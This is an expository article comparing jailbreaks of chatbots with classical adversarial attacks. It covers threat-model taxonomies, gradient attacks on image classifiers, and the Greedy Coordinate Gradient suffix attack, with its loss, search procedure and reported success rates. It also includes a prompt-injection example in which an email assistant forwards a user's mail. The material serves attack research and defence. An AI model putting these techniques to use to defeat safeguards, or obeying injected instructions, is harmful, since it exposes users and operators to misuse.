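# Jailbreaks of language models compared with adversarial attacks in classical machine learning

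## Classical attacks, jailbreaks and how an attacker is described

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. The first targets were narrow models such as spam filters and network intrusion detectors, followed by image classifiers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a more recent target. Developers give them safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop harmful output, from the model's training to a filter around it. A jailbreak is an attack in which a user gets a language model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

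On the surface, a jailbreak resembles a classical attack, since in both someone gives a finished model an unusual input and it responds in a way its makers tried to prevent. Whether lessons from classical attacks apply to jailbreaks depends on how similar the attackers are in what they want, what they know and what they can access or change, so the comparison needs a common way to describe them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They reported that more than 11,000 papers in the field had appeared on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

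### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used a network intrusion detector as their running example: a function $f$ takes a network event $x$ and returns either "normal" or "intrusion". Nobody writes $f$ by hand. A learning algorithm picks it from a family of candidates $F$ with the help of a training set $S$, which consists of examples $x_i$ and their correct labels $y_i$. To compare candidates the algorithm needs a measure of how wrong each one is, and the loss $\ell$ is that measure. It is zero when the prediction matches the label and usually positive otherwise; a common choice is the squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$. Training is then the search for

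$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

In a neural network, the candidates differ in their weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each weight. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradient as the signal for how to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Training consists of many small adjustments of this kind.

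An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which small change to the input raises the loss fastest. For example, a toy spam filter might add up a weight for every word in a message and block any message with a total above zero. The derivative of the total with respect to the count of a word is that word's weight, so anyone who can read the weights knows which words to drop. A message with a total of +1 gets through if its sender removes one word of weight +3, because the total falls to −2.

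The training formula also rests on an assumption that Barreno and colleagues call stationarity: future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training set. Attackers have every reason to break it. In a later paper, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, called learning under a broken stationarity assumption the crux of the whole problem. An attacker can break it on either side of training, and each side has its own name:

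- Evasion is an attack that changes the input to a model after training has ended. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output. In work on images, researchers usually also limit how far the pixels may change.
- Poisoning is an attack that changes the data on which a model trains.

A backdoor straddles the two. The attacker plants a behaviour during training, and it appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

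### Language models and their safeguards

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It writes whole answers by predicting one token after another. Its weights start out random, and in pre-training the developer adjusts them on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns a wide range of abilities this way, including some the developer would rather it did not use.

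Further training tries to deal with that. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the steps with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. People write ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training uses these same techniques to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal, meaning a reply that declines the request, is itself predicted text. Safety training makes such text likely after a harmful request, but the ability to comply may well survive in the weights, which is why Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" it.

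Developers also put filters outside the model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a filter a guardrail, which it defines as an algorithm that examines the model's inputs or outputs and determines whether to intervene. One of its examples is Llama Guard, which Meta made by fine-tuning one of its own small language models, or training it further for one job. Llama Guard sorts the user's message and the chatbot's answer into categories that the operator has defined. The operator can then block unsafe text or replace it with a warning.

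Llama Guard is a classifier in the sense of the previous section, even though it contains a language model. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot with such a filter may therefore have to keep the main model from refusing and also make the filter mislabel the exchange. The second task is plain evasion, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use that term for it in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. They describe attackers who change the script, the formatting or the boundaries between words while keeping the meaning. Adding a filter does not necessarily double the protection, because a filter based on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, as Vassilev and colleagues warn.

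A wrong output means something different in a jailbreak than in a classical attack, which makes jailbreak success harder to measure. A spam message is spam whatever the filter outputs, so a tester can count errors against the true labels. A jailbroken model's answer may be accurate and still be wrong because the developer has forbidden it. A judge, which can be a model or a person, therefore has to decide whether each answer counts as harmful and falls under the ban. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which the judge decides the attack succeeded. The choice of denominator can change the result greatly. A tester who tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds once on each can report 10 per cent of attempts or 100 per cent of requests.

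### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A chatbot's developer wants it to stay within limits, and its user wants a task done. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and defeats the developer's intent. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, and these make the model act against its user's intent. Vassilev and colleagues describe an assistant inside an email program that receives a message with instructions to forward other mail to the attacker. The assistant obeys, and the user, who did not ask for this, is harmed.

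Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data together in a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text that an outsider typed into a form.

The literature uses "prompt injection" more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues define it as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. On that definition, a user who overrides the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, also commits prompt injection. They call this "direct" and the third-party kind "indirect". Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaks from injections by their effect. A jailbreak makes a model violate its safety policy, while an injection makes a system treat the attacker's content as instructions. They also allow that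 jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection, so the boundary between the two remains rather unclear.

Asking whose intent the attack defeats separates jailbreaks from prompt injection more clearly. It is also practical, because the answer mostly determines the attacker's access. A user types to the model and reads its replies, while a third party plants a text and may never see what the model did with it. The techniques still overlap, and Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking among the methods open to an author of hidden instructions. Hidden text that makes a chatbot show forbidden content to someone who never asked for it defeats both intents at once, but prompt injection is the better name because a third party wrote the text.

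### Four questions about an attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and at which stage they can act. People working in computer security used threat models long before those in machine learning did, because a claim that a system is safe means little without specifying which attackers it is safe from.

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed three axes for describing attacks on learning systems. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe or exploit the trained system without affecting its training. In the terms used above, causative attacks are poisoning, and evasion is exploratory; *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* makes the same link. The second axis is the type of security violation. An integrity violation lets an intrusion pass as normal,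 while an availability violation causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker is satisfied with any missed intrusion.

Barreno and colleagues developed the scheme further in 2010. Its three axes, with two values each, give eight classes of attack, and Barreno and colleagues illustrated each class with a story about a spam filter or its users. They also explained why an attacker might target availability. A virus author wants a virus to get through the filter, but a dishonest merchant may want the filter to block a competitor's customers.

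Neither version includes privacy among the goals or has a separate axis for the attacker's knowledge, though the 2006 paper does discuss knowledge separately. Barreno and colleagues assume, as is standard in security, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they doubt that keeping the training set secret helps much. They also consider a system that answers its attacker with a message like "Request denied", which is the same kind of feedback as a chatbot's refusal. The attacker can then map which inputs the system accepts by trial and error. Without any idea of the boundary's shape, this could take a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but an attacker who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen ones.

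Huang, Joseph and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that shares its main title with the NIST report and several authors with the Berkeley papers, discussed how a particular application limits what an attacker can do. By March 2025, when NIST published the report by Vassilev and colleagues, the scheme had four dimensions, which are easy to put as questions:

1. At which stage does the attack happen, during training or after deployment?
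2. What is the attacker's goal?
3. What can the attacker control, for example training data, the model itself, or only the queries?
4. What does the attacker know about the system?

The terms used to answer the fourth question are inconsistent. In their chapter on predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may have query access. "Gray-box" attackers fall in between, for example one who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. By that definition, most people who download a language model with published weights are gray-box attackers, since few developers publish details of their training data. Yet in the chapter on generative models, Vassilev and colleagues write that such weights give "ready white-box access".

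Other surveys add to the confusion over these terms. The black-box user in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang may know which family the target model belongs to, which would probably count as grey-box knowledge under the NIST definitions. Dong and colleagues apply the terms to defences in their introduction, where "white-box" techniques alter the model during training and "black-box" ones, such as guardrails, work on a finished model from outside.

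From here on, "white-box" means having full access to the model's weights, and "black-box" means having access only to its inputs and outputs. When an attacker's access falls between the two, describing it is more informative than calling it "grey-box".

An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and succeeds against another. Transfer lets someone with white-box access to an open model attack a closed one as a black box. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues count such knowledge as part of white-box access in their definitions, and later call a jailbreak that works through several turns of conversation "adaptive". It is simpler to separate knowledge of the defence from white-box access, because an attacker can know which filter guards a chatbot without having access to any weights.

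### NIST's two lists of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive ones, which include classifiers, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. Their report opens with an index of attacks on each, arranged mainly by goal. In condensed form it looks like this:

| Heading in the index | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Three kinds of poisoning; attacks that waste time and energy | Data poisoning; prompt injection, with a separate entry for the indirect kind |
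| Integrity | Evasion, with a separate entry for black-box evasion; five kinds of poisoning, backdoors included | Three kinds of poisoning, backdoors included; both entries for prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
| Privacy | Four attacks that extract information about the model or its training data | Both entries for prompt injection, and seven others |
| Misuse | No such heading | Prompt injection |
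| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

The generative side of the index has no entry for evasion, the central attack of the classical field, or for jailbreaks. Chapter 3 of the report defines a jailbreak in its section on direct prompting attacks, those in which the attacker is the system's main user, as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". That section has the same identifier as the index entry "Prompt Injection", which is listed under all four goals. The index therefore files jailbreaks under a name that, in the usage adopted above, belongs to a different attack. Chapter 3 also mentions jailbreaks when discussing poisoning, since a backdoor trigger can act as a universal jailbreak, and when discussing indirect prompt injection.

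This is only limited evidence, because an index is meant to help readers find topics. NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues also lists an error on the page where the index begins, to be corrected in a later revision.

Vassilev and colleagues define misuse enablement as the deliberate circumvention of technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, and they present it as specific to generative AI. Wang and colleagues arrived at the same four goals in their survey and put jailbreaks under misuse. However, misuse may not be a new goal. NIST describes an integrity attack as one that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives", and a chatbot misperforms when it helps with a request it should refuse. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues defined integrity as keeping attackers away from a system's assets. Jailbreaks fit this definition too if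 the assets are taken to be the model's dangerous abilities. In their terms, a jailbreak is an exploratory integrity attack, the same class as evasion.

There is still a good reason to list jailbreaks separately from integrity attacks. When spam gets through a spam filter, the filter has failed at its only task. A language model's task is to answer, and its safeguards restrict that task. A jailbroken model still does its task, but for someone the developer meant to refuse. An integrity attack on a generative system more often deceives the user, for example with a false summary or a link to a fraudulent site. Classifying jailbreaks as integrity attacks would treat the user who is deceived and the user who is trying to misuse the model as if they were in the same position.

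The report itself does not fully separate the two fields. In the chapter on predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list an attack on chatbots as an example of evasion against text models, although it is a jailbreak by their own definition. The attack gets past a refusal by drawing a forbidden term as a picture made of characters. In chapter 3, they also compare jailbreaks found by optimisation to the white-box evasion attacks of chapter 2.

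Neither list includes fairness, so an attack meant to make a model treat one group worse than another does not clearly fit in either. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do include fairness among their security objectives.

### A spam sender and a jailbreaker

The four questions are easier to judge with two example attackers. Barreno and colleagues describe a "shifty spammer", a sender who disguises spam to get it past a filter and has no influence over the filter's training. The other attacker is a member of the public who tries to jailbreak a commercial chatbot by typing to it.

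| Question | Spam sender | Jailbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | After the filter's training | After safety training, with the chatbot in public use |
| Goal | Integrity: the filter labels spam as normal mail | Misuse: the chatbot gives an answer its developer forbids |
| Capability | Writes the message; cannot alter the training data or the filter | Writes the queries; cannot alter the weights or the filters around them |
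| Knowledge | Probably the kind of learning algorithm; perhaps some of the filter's decisions | Inputs and outputs only; perhaps the model's name and its maker's published rules |

The spam sender and the jailbreaker are nearly interchangeable on three of the table's four rows, but their goals differ. The spam sender's message has to work on a human reader after it passes the filter, so any disguise that makes the message harder to read loses the sender sales. The jailbreaker's query doesn't have to work on a human reader, so it can be gibberish to a person as long as the model's answer is useful. But the jailbreaker needs much more from the model than the single wrong label that is enough for the spam sender. The model has to produce a whole answer that is both forbidden and good enough to use.

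A jailbreaker gets better feedback than a spam sender. The spam sender may be unable to tell whether a message was blocked or ignored without opening an account behind the same filter. The jailbreaker sees the chatbot's refusal at once and can reword the request and try again.

Small changes to either person's row describe a different attacker. If the filter retrains regularly on incoming mail, the sender can first send harmless messages that contain the vocabulary of a coming campaign. This is poisoning, which Barreno and colleagues also describe. If the chatbot's weights are public, the jailbreaker can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The goal is still misuse, but the attacker now controls the model, and Vassilev and colleagues classify this separately as fine-tuning circumvention. If the text that misleads the chatbot comes from a web page its user asked it to summarise, the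 user is no longer the attacker, and the attack is prompt injection.

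## Gradient attacks on image classifiers and on chatbots

An attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input against a neural network, just as against the toy spam filter. Such attacks are fast and reliable on images but have been slow and inconsistent on text, even though a jailbreaker can type anything and an attacker on images usually has to leave the picture looking the same.

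### Raising the loss within a limit

Suppose a classifier $f$ gives an image $x$ its correct label $y$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a small change to each of the numbers that make up the image, and tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on it. A typical limit is 8/255, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in *Position* as an example of a simple threat model. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the range.

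Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way to approximate the solution, the fast gradient sign method:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Discard the size of each entry in the gradient and keep its sign.
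4. Move every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its sign.

The adversarial example is $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$. The attacker can ignore the sizes of the gradient's components because the limit $\epsilon$ applies to each pixel value separately. Changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another, so the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount.

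A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means "cat". The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.003, but all 1,000 together lower it by about 3.1. An image that scored +2 now scores about −1.1, so the classifier no longer labels it a cat.

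With only 100 inputs, the same attack would shift the score by 0.31 and fail. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general shift as $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ weights of average size $m$, so it grows with the number of inputs while the limit $\epsilon$ stays fixed. Random noise is far weaker because most of the changes cancel. If each input moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by about 0.1. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

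The method also worked well on real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its range. They justified this generous limit by noting that people can still read the digits. One neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The researchers took such results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

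That explanation has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its basic assumption, that the network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found the output to be less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The toy sum is exact for a linear classifier but a rough guide to how small changes add up in a neural network.

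When the loss is curved, the gradient at the original image becomes less accurate as the image changes, so a single large step may use up much of the permitted change to little effect. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates for the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rates stayed between 63 and 69 per cent as the limit on the change to each pixel rose from 2 to 32 steps of the pixel scale.

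Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started each run from a random point within the limit and repeated

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} \ell)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ resets any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original to that limit. The attacker then computes the gradient again at the new point. On the linear classifier above, the gradient never changes, so steps of 2/255 from the original image produce the same image as the fast gradient sign method after four rounds, and further rounds don't change it. On a curved loss, the later gradients can lead to a better adversarial image.

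Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, letting the attacks change each pixel value by at most eight steps on the pixel scale. They had trained their network on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. It correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images, 56.1 per cent of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method and 45.8 per cent of those attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

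Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the search was missing much stronger attacks. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Isolated stronger attacks could still exist, but the conjecture gives testers a reason to treat a failed attack as some evidence of robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), projected gradient descent is still the standard benchmark for defences.

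### Why images have a limit and jailbreaks do not

An attack on an image classifier only counts if the image's correct label stays the same. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier outputs "dog", the classifier is correct, as Rando and colleagues point out. No formula can check for every image that the correct label is unchanged, so researchers limit how much each pixel can change instead. If no pixel in a photograph of a cat has changed by more than 8/255, the picture almost certainly still shows a cat.

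The stand-in fails when the limit is too generous. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. Mądry and colleagues used this to question an earlier paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy with a limit of 0.7 of the range. The limit also excludes many larger changes that leave a cat recognisable. Rando and colleagues therefore describe resistance within the limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

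A jailbreak needs no such stand-in, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. If a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon, it doesn't matter whether the user's message resembled an earlier, innocent one. Success depends only on the output, so Rando and colleagues conclude that the input has no meaningful bound. Jailbreak research has therefore almost always left the input unbounded.

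Some restrictions remain, but they come from the chatbot's design rather than from a limit on the distance between inputs. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes one. A chat application wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking, and a user cannot change them, so the last thing the model reads before it answers is never the attacker's own text. The paper also notes that prompt injection may face tighter constraints than a jailbreak, where the attacker does not need to hide anything. A user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output, but Rando and colleagues would not count that as a new vulnerability.

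Testers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing the limit on how much it may change the image, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. A sound attack must then succeed, because the attacker could swap in a different picture, so a failure means the test is faulty. Attacks on chatbots have no such limit to remove, so testers don't have this check. Automated attacks on chatbots often fail, and a failure could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

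### Gradients on text before chatbots

A pixel value can move by a tiny amount, but a letter can't. There is nothing between "a" and "b" for the attacker to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked around this by representing each character as a list of zeros with a single one at that character's place in the alphabet. Swapping "a" for "b" means lowering one entry from 1 to 0 and raising another from 0 to 1. The gradient has a value for each entry, and so the estimated effect of the swap on the loss is

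$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. Testing each swap directly would take a separate forward pass.

But the estimate can be badly wrong, because a swap is a large jump. Suppose the loss changes by $2t - 3t^2$ along the straight line from the current character, at $t=0$, to a candidate, at $t=1$. The slope at the start is 2, so the estimate predicts that the swap will raise the loss by 2, but it actually lowers the loss by 1. A pixel attack that moved a tenth of the way along such a line would raise the loss by 0.17, close to the estimated 0.2. The loss is highest at $t=1/3$, which doesn't correspond to any character.

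Ebrahimi and colleagues still fooled a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. Their search kept the ten most promising sets of edits at each stage and could change up to 10 per cent of an article's characters. It succeeded on more than 90 per cent of articles, even when success required the classifier to be 90 per cent confident in the wrong topic. When the required confidence was only 50 per cent, the search changed an average of 4.18 per cent of an article's characters. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49 to 85.71 per cent.

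Word swaps were much less successful because the correct label had to stay the same. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct label, so it doesn't produce an adversarial example. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were close in meaning and had the same part of speech, with further rules to keep the sentence grammatical. Under those rules, one or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2 per cent of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

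In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same error when added to any input, leaving the original text unchanged. The search averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, used it to rank possible replacements for each token, tested the highest-ranked ones and repeated. One target was a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word cut its accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent on pairs where the second sentence did follow.

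Wallace and colleagues ran a similar search on GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 generates text instead of assigning labels, so they searched for a sequence that raised the probability of about thirty racist statements they had written. When they put the resulting sequence in front of unrelated text, GPT-2 wrote new racist text. The goal was already close to that of a jailbreak, since the output was objectionable whatever the user had written. But GPT-2 had no safety training, so the attack had no refusals to overcome.

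### One chatbot attacked through text and through images

By 2023 there were chatbots with safety training and open weights, and Carlini and colleagues tried the existing gradient attacks on them. They took harmless conversations and looked for up to 30 extra tokens that would make the model's reply contain a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. A simple word search decided whether the attack had worked. They used two attacks from earlier papers, ARCA and GBDA, and three models. With the extra tokens placed after the user's question, the success rates were:

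| Model | Training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Neither chat nor safety training | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | Chat training only | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Chat and safety training | 8% | 1% |

Safety training can hardly explain all the low success rates in the table, though the table seems to favour it. When Carlini and colleagues placed the tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded on 2 per cent of attempts against LLaMA and 6 per cent against Vicuna. LLaMA, which had no safety training, therefore resisted at least as well as Vicuna, which had some.

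The attacks may instead have been too weak to show whether the models were robust. To check, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had solutions. They put huge numbers of short token sequences in front of snippets from Wikipedia, ran GPT-2 on each, and picked out next tokens that appeared only about once in a million tries. This brute-force search had therefore already found at least one sequence that produces each chosen token. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these cases and GBDA 3.1 per cent. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to 30.6 and 9.5 per cent.

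Images gave a very different result. In chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, a vision model turns the picture into lists of numbers of the same kind that the language model uses internally for tokens, and the language model processes them with the text. The path from pixels to answer is therefore continuous, so Carlini and colleagues could attack it with ordinary projected gradient descent. They started from random noise, set the perturbation limit so high that it had no effect, and ran at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on all four versions of the models they tested.

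The changes were small, although the attack did not require them to be. Carlini and colleagues measured them by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the averages ranged from 0.86 for the model LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They reported these figures only to show how easy the attack was.

One of the models, Mini GPT-4, contained Vicuna with its weights unchanged. ARCA had succeeded on at most 8 per cent of attempts against Vicuna, while projected gradient descent succeeded on every attempt against Mini GPT-4. Because the language model was the same, safety training cannot explain the gap, which came from a difference in what the attacker could search.

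A successful image attack does not show that a text with the same effect exists. A picture can produce internal numbers that match no token in the vocabulary, so it can put the model in states that typed messages may be unable to reach. The tests with known solutions don't settle the question either, because they used GPT-2 and harmless target tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better search might draw harmful output from text-only models with safety training.

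### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, 2023) introduced a better search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a run of tokens that usually looks like gibberish.

Any gradient attack needs a loss, and harmfulness has no formula. Zou and colleagues used a stand-in, the probability that the model's answer begins with a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. For a request $q$, a suffix $s$ and an opening phrase of $M$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_M$, the loss is

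$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(t_m \mid q, s, t_1, \dots, t_{m-1}).$$

The attacker tries to make the opening phrase likely by minimizing this loss. The formula does not include the rest of the answer, but it tends to follow anyway, because the most likely continuation of an agreeing first sentence is the promised content.

Zou and colleagues considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would be too specific, because a request has many acceptable answers and the model may give most of them a higher probability than the one the attacker wrote. A single agreeing word would be too loose, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word likely. Restating the request in the opening phrase keeps the answer on the subject.

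The search combines the gradient estimate from *HotFlip* with direct testing. At each step, the gradient is used to shortlist promising replacements for every token in the suffix. The attacker tries a random sample of them on the model, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process. Testing matters because a replacement that looks good based on the gradient may turn out to be bad, as in the example of the misleading slope.

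They also make the attack take much more computation. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so a 20-token suffix took 256,000 model evaluations. The image attack by Carlini and colleagues also ran for up to 500 steps, but each step needed one gradient and changed every pixel at once. Even 256,000 evaluations cover a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes in total.

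Zou and colleagues tested Greedy Coordinate Gradient on two open chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and compared it with three earlier methods. The strongest of these, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way, but it chooses one position in the suffix before looking for replacements instead of considering all positions together. Both methods had the same number of evaluations.

| Task | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Llama-2, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, Greedy Coordinate Gradient |
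|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Comply with a request, one suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Comply with 25 requests, one suffix for all | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| Comply with 100 new requests, same suffix | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

The conjecture was right, at least for these models. Both methods came close to the maximum on Vicuna, so those results are little help in judging which search is better at getting a model to comply. The gap on Llama-2 is large and comes from a seemingly minor change to the search. A single suffix for many requests also did better on Llama-2 than a separate suffix for each, which is surprising because the task looks harder. Some of the suffixes also transferred to closed commercial chatbots.

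The comparison does not show how much of the success came from the gradient, because all three earlier methods also used gradients and Zou and colleagues did not include a search that chose its swaps purely at random. Rando and colleagues are sceptical and call this kind of search "extremely inefficient and close to random search".

### Gradient attacks on text in 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but the method has barely changed. In October 2026, *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* still used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, with the same loss, as its representative optimisation-based attack. Recent tests have given conflicting results on how well it works.

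*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports more favourable results, including the first successful attack of this kind on a model with 20 billion weights, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. Larger models were harder to attack but still vulnerable. The attacks succeeded more often with prompts that asked for code than with the usual harmful requests.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) measured how a model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when predicting the next one, changes during the attack. It tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, using suffixes of 60 tokens and 2,000 steps, well above the original settings. As the search went on, the models gave less and less attention to the harmful request. In Gemma 2, the median fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The suffix may work by drawing attention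 away from the words that would trigger a refusal, but the fact that attention drops during the attack doesn't prove that the drop makes the attack succeed.

*Sockpuppetting* (2026) found much less success with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which did about as well on Gemma and Llama 3.1 as sending the harmful request with no attack. The paper suggests that developers have probably trained newer models against well-known attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also remarks, without measuring it, that the latest models have better defences against these suffixes. But *Sockpuppetting* used its own version of the attack, which stopped early when it no longer found improvements, and the paper warns against treating the result as the most the attack can achieve.

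Published success rates for Greedy Coordinate Gradient vary widely, even on one old model. *Sockpuppetting* lists rates of 88, 68, 43, 33 and 23.7 per cent on Llama-2-7B from five different papers, and attributes the spread to randomness in the search. A difference in tasks may be a simpler explanation for part of it. Zou and colleagues reported 88 per cent for one suffix on the 25 requests used to build it, and 56 per cent for a separate suffix per request. Papers that compare their results with the 88 per cent may have been measuring a different task.

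The measured success rate also depends on the scoring method. Some tests score only the start of the answer, which is almost what the attack optimises, but a model can begin with an agreeing phrase and then write something harmless. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* compared this kind of scoring with a language model that judged the meaning of the whole answer, and the judge found substantially fewer successes.

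Researchers who attack chatbots professionally have mostly turned from gradient attacks to other methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe gradient attacks on text as "still unreliable" and recommend searching over readable text directly, for instance with a second language model that proposes prompts and learns from the results. They also point out that image attacks have an unusual history. In most of computer security, skilled people find the best attacks, but for image classifiers, a short program such as projected gradient descent did far better than any person could. People who write jailbreaks by hand still routinely beat automated attacks on chatbots, although researchers had expected programs to do better there too.

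Gradient attacks on chatbots are unreliable, but they can still work. Against one defence, an optimised prompt meant to block harmful requests, Nasr and colleagues reached a success rate of 96 per cent with a gradient attack and 98 per cent with their preferred learning method. Such a success is as informative as one on images, because it proves that the defence can fail. A failed gradient attack, however, is much weaker evidence of robustness for a chatbot than for an image classifier. Schwinn and colleagues note that white-box attacks could generally break undefended image classifiers of any size, whereas automated attacks on text often fall well short of 100 per cent success even when the model has no added defence. They conclude that such attacks make language models look more robust than they are.

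## Reworded spam and hand-written jailbreaks

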